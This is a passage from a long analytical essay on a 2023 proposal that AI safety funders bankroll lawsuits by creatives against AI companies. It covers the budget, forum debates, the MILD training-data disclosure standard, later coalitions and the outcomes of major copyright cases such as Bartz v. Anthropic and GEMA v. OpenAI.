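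Ellen based the plan on the work of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. In Ellen's account, these lawsuits kept coal from expanding under the Trump administration while Congress was still arguing about the climate. But a coal plant needs permits for a particular site, so a fault in the paperwork can stop it. Because training an AI model requires no permit, a plaintiff has to show that the training itself broke the law, and then persuade a judge to forbid it even though damages might be a sufficient remedy.

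Lawsuits also cost money, which creatives and AI-ethics researchers lacked and safety funders had. Ellen wanted the funders to give it without conditions. A reader of *4 types of AGI selection* doubted that a lack of money kept researchers at AI companies, since some probably just liked the job. The reader guessed that many would quit if someone paid them all a generous basic income, but worried about the incentives this would create for others. Ellen agreed that a lack of funding did not directly limit resignations, but said campaigns to persuade researchers to quit needed money.

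### The budget

By the time of the Manifund proposal, Ellen had spent about six months making contacts. They included leaders of the Concept Art Association, the European Guild for AI Regulation, the National Association of Voice Actors, the Authors Guild and DAIR. Ellen had also co-organised a "Legal Actions Day" in Brussels, after which the head of litigation at a longtermist organisation decided to "probably" hire two experts to compare European legal routes. Ellen had done all this in spare time, and the funding for Ellen's work at AI Safety Camp had just run out. One or more wealthy donors might contribute, but not for at least three months, so the request was mainly for money to cover the gap:

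| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six months of Ellen's pay as coordinator | $40,000 |
| Tony Trupia's continuing campaign against OpenAI, as a litigant without a lawyer | $40,000 |
| Research to prepare a class action by data workers against OpenAI | $45,000 |
| Research to prepare a European copyright case | $45,000 |
| Two legal experts for four weeks, at about $150 an hour, to compare European legal routes | $48,000 |

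Donations would cover Ellen's pay first, and a donor who gave more could choose one of the other items. The five items total $218,000, less than the Concept Art Association had raised for its first year of lobbying. Hardly any of Ellen's budget would pay for arguing a case in court, which Ellen expected to cost much more. Ellen wrote that the field could "absorb millions of dollars". Once donations passed $85,000, Ellen planned to open an account with a fiscal sponsor (a charity that holds money for a project) and recruit a panel of lawyers to advise on which cases to support.

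### Would the lawsuits slow AI?

One commenter on *We are not alone* liked the existing lawsuits and hoped they would slow the big companies, but feared that creatives would settle for money. The commenter thought that royalties, or a universal basic income plus a share of the profits, might satisfy most people who had lost work but would leave the extinction risk in place. They wanted new resources to go towards an indefinite global pause, which they said would solve both problems. Ellen replied that AI companies would never pay for a universal basic income, and that creatives wanted to be asked for consent as well as paid. Ellen wrote that, in practice, creatives wanted no large models reproducing their works, which was "locally aligned" with what safety advocates wanted.

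The reply about basic income is plausible, but it leaves out licensing, which would be cheaper and which many creatives would probably accept. Lawsuits could still slow AI by making it more expensive. *Legal assistance for victims of AI*, another EA Forum post, proposes a charity to help people harmed by AI, partly because greater legal risk would make AI a less attractive investment. The claims would have to be large enough to worry investors, but they would not need to win an injunction.

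The same commenter thought the courts were too slow, because safety advocates had to move ten times faster than climate campaigners and OpenAI could keep appealing until a ruling no longer mattered. The commenter offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within six to twelve months. Ellen did not name one, but replied that a global pause would take even longer, since diplomats took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a nuclear non-proliferation treaty even though people could see what a nuclear bomb did. Each lawsuit, Ellen argued, involves only a few parties, and many can run at once.

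Ellen then asked how a pause would come about, since so far there were only a lot of signatures and some good tweets. The commenter suggested mass protest and letters to politicians, perhaps by 1–10% of the people who told pollsters they did not want AGI. Ellen welcomed that as a step but still saw no way to enforce a pause. Each argued better against the other's approach than for their own. The artists' suit against Stability AI took nine months just to reach a ruling on which claims could go ahead.

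A second commenter warned that lost cases set precedents, and said that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had weakened the agency's position by losing suits against technology companies. Ellen agreed, and the Manifund proposal had already warned that a badly prepared case could create a harmful precedent or prevent the same group from suing again. Ellen thought the Stable Diffusion complaint contained technical mistakes, and wanted to prepare the European case more carefully. European civil-law courts are not bound by precedent as US courts are, but their judges still look at earlier decisions. Careful preparation takes time, which makes the objection about slowness harder to answer. The risk of a harmful precedent also contradicts the claim in *We are not alone* that the most a company can do against a lawsuit is try not to lose.

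This commenter also thought suits over workers and pollution were poorly targeted. In their view, OpenAI and Meta paid their staff well, and enough researchers were unconcerned about extinction that the companies had no need to deceive anyone. They also argued that an AI that runs on nuclear or geothermal power is as dangerous as one that runs on coal. They added that laws punishing harm afterwards suit a product that causes damage gradually, but not an AI that suddenly becomes dangerous during development.

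Ellen conceded that companies could replace worried researchers with unworried ones, and that clean power would not make an AI safer. But Ellen argued that the companies also relied on a much larger number of underpaid data workers on short contracts, and that mining and chip production were toxic whatever the source of power. Ellen also did not think an AI could become dangerous so abruptly, given how much it has to interact with a complicated world. That last answer is of little use to a safety advocate who does expect sudden danger. For them, the value of a pollution suit is the delay it causes.

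Another commenter defended suits of this kind with an analogy in which an environmental group wants to stop a coal plant. Local residents oppose the plant only because it would spoil their view, and the builders have not obtained proper planning permission. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the residents but not the group. The commenter thought the group would be "insane" not to support the residents, because a suit would cost the builders money and delay them, new sites are hard to find, and the project may well collapse. Most of the work would also fall to people who would otherwise not have helped. Ellen was delighted with the comparison and thought such practical reasons were enough to justify some funding.

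The analogy works only if new sites are hard to find. New sources of training data seem fairly easy to find, since companies can license text or generate it. The analogy fits data centres much better. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in the United States in 2025, and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. More than 800 community groups in 49 states took part, mostly worried about water and electricity bills. Some of those projects will presumably go ahead later or elsewhere, but the sums are large, and the groups do not need to believe in extinction risk to oppose data centres.

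Lawsuits over pollution may have come sooner than Ellen expected. Common Dreams' *Musk's xAI Is Showing Us Exactly Why We Need Public Interest Lawsuits* (2025) reports that the civil-rights organisation NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center were preparing to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act for allegedly running several dozen turbines at its Colossus data centre without a permit. Challenging a particular site over a missing permit is close to the Sierra Club's method. Ellen had put computing power last because its harm is hard to trace, but residents can easily trace pollution to a turbine next door.

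### Relations with the AI companies

A commenter who opposed Ellen's tactics wanted to combine an inside game of cooperating with the companies to influence them and an outside game of pressuring them through protest, law or lawsuits. He or she accepted protests and a government moratorium but thought "nuisance lawsuits" would turn sympathetic insiders against safety advocates and make them doubt the advocates' good faith. The commenter thought this might be worthwhile if the lawsuits would save everyone, but that they would probably be only a minor nuisance.

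Ellen answered that good relations had mainly helped the companies to scale. Animal-welfare organisations negotiate with companies, but they also publish the companies' failings, draft binding commitments and increase public pressure until the companies sign. If safety advocates were too afraid of losing access to press the companies, the companies held the power. The commenter agreed that the old approach had failed because it relied too much on influencing the companies from the inside. After that, they differed mainly over how much pressure to apply.

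The worry about good faith explains why someone might accept a moratorium, which would stop a company's main work, but reject a copyright suit, which might only cost it money. A safety advocate who calls for a moratorium states the real reason for it, but one who funds a copyright suit without caring much about copyright may seem to be using the complaint as a pretext. This is close to Barnett's worry about honesty. Ellen, who did care about the creatives' complaint, was less exposed to this charge than the funders would have been.

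Ellen also distrusted the inside game because safety advocates had helped to finance the companies. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, posted on 5 July 2023, Ellen lists early investments in DeepMind by Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, and investments in Anthropic by Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The post also lists less direct help, such as job recommendations and the research training at Ellen's AI Safety Camp. Ellen asks what would have happened without all this support.

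Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that the OpenAI grant was probably the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He said it bought a seat on OpenAI's board, and that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment while speeding up the AI race by 0.001% would be "an amazingly good trade". NickLaing, another commenter, doubted this and guessed, with little confidence, that speeding up the race by even 0.1% would do more harm than such a shift in focus would do good. Greenblatt thought the money mattered much less than the people. He estimated that effective altruists and longtermists working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, although the grant was not responsible for most of them being there. This estimate supports Ellen's suspicion more than the sums of money do, though Greenblatt still thought their presence was probably good on balance.

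Another commenter, zchuang, thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. Will Aldred pointed out in November that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, while the amount used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate, it would be about 311 times larger after four years, and a fifth of the original supply would be less than 0.1% of it. In an interview that a commenter quoted, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, ranked the grant among neither the organization's better grants nor its worse ones.

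In February 2024 Ellen went further, arguing in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety researchers there could not keep up with the growing complexity of the models, and that their work helped the companies build and sell more capable products. Ellen added that findings about dangerous capabilities could inspire colleagues to build them. Benjamin Hilton, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, disagreed and wrote that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some people.

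### Ellen as a bridge-builder

Ellen also hoped that paying for lawsuits would ease the quarrel between AI safety advocates and AI-ethics campaigners. A commenter who admired Futerman's essay on a shared battle was sympathetic but had grown pessimistic, and doubted that a peace offering from the safety side alone would achieve much. Ellen accepted that the two communities were "never going to like each other", but argued that the campaigners resented how much money flowed through AI safety while its members seemed indifferent to present harms. Ellen thought that funding lawsuits without conditions would directly address that resentment, and would also help to restrict AI, so the safety side would not be making a sacrifice.

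These aims are hard to combine. Funders cannot stop creatives from settling for royalties unless they attach conditions to the money, which would make it payment for a service. The campaigners would also have reason to see a gift as less generous once they learned that it served the donors' own purposes.

The plan needed someone whom both sides trusted, and on Manifund a potential donor called J C doubted that Ellen was that person. J C thought it rude and misleading of Ellen to ask effective altruists for a salary, and mention some of them in the proposal, while regularly insulting them on Twitter. One of the tweets J C quoted referred to "the longtermist AI con game". J C also asked how suing companies could cause less conflict than cooperating with them. Ellen replied that lawsuits are normal business and concern specific harms, so they avoid ideological disputes.

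Kerry Vaughan saw this as an attempt to discredit Ellen for criticising the community, and offered Ellen $500 in support of the courage that criticism took. J C replied that constructive debate was welcome, but that insults were relevant when someone wanted money to handle delicate political situations better than others had. Ellen stood by the quotations, listed more specific criticisms, and pointed to tweets that also disagreed with Gebru and with Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism. Ellen wrote of having "reached my limit" after more than a hundred conversations with people who then carried on as before.

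Vaughan was right that donors should not punish criticism, but J C's point was about whether Ellen suited this particular job. J C would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march. Ellen had asked for six months' pay for "initial coordination and bridge-building", but wrote in the comments below the proposal that there was little point in trying to bridge the gap while people worried about AI risk kept to their own circles.

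## What followed: joint projects, wider coalitions and court results

Ellen's plan led to some meetings, a small research project and a proposed standard for disclosing training data, but there is no sign that it led to a lawsuit. The International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, hosted the Legal Actions Day in mid-2023. Two pieces of work were meant to follow: a comparison of European legal routes, which depended on money from a wealthy donor, and free initial advice on a European copyright case from lawyers the Good Lobby would find, according to Manifund's *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*. The main European judgments since then came from suits by a photographer, a picture agency and a music-rights society, and Ellen is not known to have helped with any of them.

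There is also no sign that donors funded the Manifund request. The project page shows no money raised, and the only offer in the comments was Vaughan's $500. Ellen had sought $40,000 for Tony Trupia's campaign against OpenAI, but Trupia's suit had stalled by 2024, as Ellen reported in *Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI*.

Ellen tried again with a project for the 2024 AI Safety Camp. The project aimed to win injunctions over data laundering that would pause the training and use of large models. Ellen was working with the Creative Rights Coalition, an "underground" group of artists, writers, coders and machine-learning researchers, and wanted up to five more people, especially lawyers.

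### MILD, a standard for disclosing training data

One of those who joined, Marcel Mir, had just finished a law degree with a thesis on transparency under the EU's AI Act. Mir recalls in a comment on Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the work began as a simple technical answer to one of the Act's requirements. Mir, Ellen and the machine-learning developer Alex Champandard turned it into *MILD: Minimal Item-Level Documentation of Training Data*, which went to the US standards agency NIST in early 2024. The version sent to NIST lists no authors.

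Under MILD, a company would publish a list with one entry for each book, article, picture or recording that it took from others. It would not have to publish the works themselves. Each entry would give the item's title, size, author and file type, where and when the company got it, the legal basis for using it, and two codes computed from the content.

The first code is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. A novelist could run the formula on her e-book and search the company's list for the result. A match would prove, for practical purposes, that the company had copied that exact file. Finding no match would prove much less, because the company might have used another edition or stripped out the formatting.

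For the second code, MILD suggests the International Standard Content Code, which gives similar codes to similar content, so that a resized picture or a reformatted book can still be found. The novelist could also search by title or web address. These searches depend on the company keeping an honest list, and an author who doubted the list would still need a regulator or a court to inspect the data.

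Such a list for LAION's 5.8 billion images would fill about 2.9 terabytes, assuming 500 bytes per entry. That is manageable for a company that can store the images.

Evidence of copying matters a great deal in court. The authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 could cite the company's confirmation that it had trained on the Pile, a public dataset containing pirated books. MILD would give every author that kind of evidence, even if the company admitted nothing and no employee leaked anything.

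However, MILD would do little to stop companies from building larger models, even though the project that produced this rule began by seeking injunctions to pause large models. MILD's stated benefits include lower legal risk for companies and a market for "legally sourced and high-quality data". Sevilla had warned in 2022 that stronger data rights might create such a market and end up helping developers.

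The project received $10,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a regular funder of AI safety work, so some safety money went to a cause that creatives shared. In summer 2024 the team submitted MILD to a consultation by the EU's AI Office, and Mir reports that artists' organisations took an interest. Mir later took a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation.

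The European Commission chose a much less detailed template, published in July 2025, which asks companies for a summary of their training data. Companies name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources in general terms, and list the web domains they scraped most, usually the top 10% by volume. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, conclude that this gives transparency in aggregate but not in detail. A novelist can learn from the summary that a company scraped a particular website, but usually not whether it copied her book.

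European musicians were already campaigning on the same issue. That month more than 30 of them posted videos asking EU politicians to enforce the Act's transparency rules properly, according to Complete Music Update's *EU is watering down AI protections say musicians* (2025). Nothing suggests that Ellen's team influenced the musicians or the template.

### Ellen's later course

In October 2024 Ellen helped organise Stop AI's planned blockade of OpenAI's San Francisco office, and the following April argued in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) that a crash would weaken the companies enough for their opponents to restrict them. Ellen then bet $5,000 against $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. According to a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the other side has already asked for payment. Austin Chen of Manifund was wary of this agenda,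 and gave AI Safety Camp $1,000 for its 11th edition but hesitated to give much more, partly because Chen found the campaign to stop or pause AI polarising and thought that getting AGI sooner might be good.

### Coalitions that formed without Ellen

The clearest case of creatives and safety advocates backing the same bill came in California in 2024. SB 1047 was a safety bill that did not address copyright. It was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as mass-casualty attacks, and to be able to shut the model down.

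In September 2024 more than 125 actors, directors, writers and musicians asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill that AI safety advocates also supported. The signatories included J.J. Abrams, Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Less than two weeks earlier he had signed two bills the union wanted for its own members, restricting the use of digital replicas of performers without consent. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker safety law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

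In this alliance, creatives supported the safety advocates' rules, the reverse of the alliance Barnett had warned against. They gave catastrophic risk as their reason, so nobody needed to hide a motive. Safety advocates also lost no data for alignment research.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed, alongside AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and political figures from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice. The statement had no legal force, and signing it took far less commitment than sharing money or staff would. Well-known performers also do not speak for the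 illustrators who protested on ArtStation.

Two months later Gordon-Levitt and other film-makers launched the Creators Coalition on AI. It called for consent and payment for creative work, protection of jobs, and safeguards against misuse and deepfakes. It did not oppose AI as such, and its main demands did not include a ban on superintelligence. Gordon-Levitt thus supported both causes through separate organisations.

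Different groups also opposed OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit parent's control of its business. Ellen's *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, from April 2025, includes letters from the consumer group Public Citizen, Californian non-profits, former OpenAI employees worried about safety, and OpenAI's competitor Meta. Ellen was pleased that opponents ranged "from skeptics to doomers" and included creatives campaigning for copyright. Most of these groups wrote separately, for their own reasons, to the same few officials. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed a restructuring on that basis in October, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Critics had wanted more, but none of the joint statements led to as large a concession.

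AI-ethics campaigners remained less receptive to the safety camp than performers were. Emily Bender, one of the *Stochastic Parrots* team, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, published the book *The AI Con* in 2025. They support writers and artists who resist AI, but they treat people who predict doom and those who promise abundance as part of the same hype. Campaigners who share this view think an alliance built around superintelligence would help to sell the companies' products. Many performers do not share this objection, which may be why they were easier to recruit.

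### What the courts decided

Creatives and publishers found their own money for lawsuits. Ellen had counted six class actions by creatives in the United States in September 2023, and by March 2025 was sharing a map of 40 American copyright suits against AI companies, according to a list of Ellen's forum posts. European cases are now numerous enough for the law firm Taylor Wessing to keep an *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*. These are the results of six prominent cases:

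| Case | Main result | Did the court stop training? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneschke v. LAION (Hamburg, September 2024) | Copying pictures to build the dataset was lawful research | No | None |
| Concord v. Anthropic (California, March 2025) | Judge refused a preliminary injunction | No | None at that stage |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (California, June 2025) | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | No | $1.5 billion, by settlement |
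| Kadrey v. Meta (California, June 2025) | Training was fair use on the evidence presented | No | None for training |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (London, November 2025) | The model was not an infringing copy; Getty won a small part of its trade-mark claim | No | None for copyright |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich, November 2025) | The model had memorised the lyrics of nine songs | Only for use of those lyrics | Damages, amount left open |

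Bartz was the creatives' biggest financial success. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully scan the books it had bought, but could not keep the pirated copies as a permanent library. Under the ruling, companies can use books fairly cheaply without permission by buying and scanning one copy of each.

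The piracy claim remained, and statutory damages made it dangerous. The final list had about 482,000 books. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the legal minimum of $750 per book, and about $72 billion, enough to destroy the company, at the maximum of $150,000. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept the models it had trained.

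Anthropic could afford the settlement. It had just raised $13 billion, and in August 2025 its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $5 billion. At that rate, the settlement cost about three and a half months of revenue. A commenter on the crash bet, citing the LA Times, puts annualised revenue at $9 billion by the end of the year, which would make the cost two months of revenue. The payment was large enough to discourage piracy, but it hardly limited Anthropic's ability to build bigger models.

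The case also resolved two of the 2023 arguments, at least for one group of authors. They did take money, as one of Ellen's critics had predicted, but the case moved faster than that critic feared. The two sides settled about a year after the authors sued. The artists' suit against Stability AI was slower. The judge let their amended copyright claims go forward in August 2024, nineteen months after they sued.

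Ellen had placed most hope in injunctions, and Concord v. Anthropic tested them directly. Music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued. She refused, without deciding whether the training was fair use. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* gives two of her reasons. The publishers had asked for an order that was too vague to enforce, and they had described the harm to their reputation and market only in general terms. The firm advises future plaintiffs to show specific harm from the training itself, rather than from the model's output, and to explain why money could not make up for it. Showing that money is not enough may become harder as more publishers sell licences, because each deal helps a judge put a price on the harm.

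Thirteen authors lost Kadrey v. Meta because they prepared their case poorly. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training AI models on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. But the authors barely argued this and offered no useful evidence for it. The decision binds only them, and it gives later plaintiffs a fairly clear idea of what to prove.

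The European results were mixed, although Ellen had thought the EU was the best place to sue. In the LAION case, the photographer Robert Kneschke argued that LAION's dataset was not really for research because LAION had links with companies such as Stability AI. Ellen had made a similar argument in 2023. The Hamburg court rejected Kneschke's argument because he had not shown that any company controlled LAION or had privileged access to its results. A higher court upheld the outcome in December 2025.

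GEMA, the German music-rights society, did much better. It showed that simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce well-known lyrics almost word for word. The Munich court held that the lyrics were therefore stored in the model's weights, that this counted as copying, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop using the lyrics in this way, disclose how it had used them and pay damages. Of the six cases, this one came closest to what Ellen wanted, but it concerned nine songs and the ruling was open to appeal. If higher courts applied the same reasoning to every work a model has memorised, companies might have to retrain their models or pay for very broad licences.

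A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken nearly the opposite view of Stable Diffusion, holding that its weights did not store copies of Getty's pictures. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. Any national lawsuit against training has this weakness, since a company can train its models in a country with more permissive laws.

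An older case suggests that lawsuits do more damage to small companies than to large ones. In 2020 the publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used the publisher's legal summaries to train a search tool. Ross closed the following year, saying that the lawsuit had drained its funds and made it hard to raise more money. In February 2025, a judge ruled that the copying was not fair use. Legal costs can therefore stop a company before a court rules, as some supporters of lawsuits had hoped. But the companies that most worry safety advocates can pay their lawyers for decades.

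Suits over how people use AI may restrict companies more directly than suits over data, which Ellen had put first. *Policy in Action* describes how the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that warns about both present harms and the AI race, has helped launch lawsuits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google over psychological harm to users. In one, filed in October 2024, a mother blamed a Character.AI chatbot for the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. A year later, facing several such suits and pressure from regulators, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. None of the six copyright cases had forced a company to withdraw a product from so many of its users, though the ban did not limit how capable the underlying models could become.
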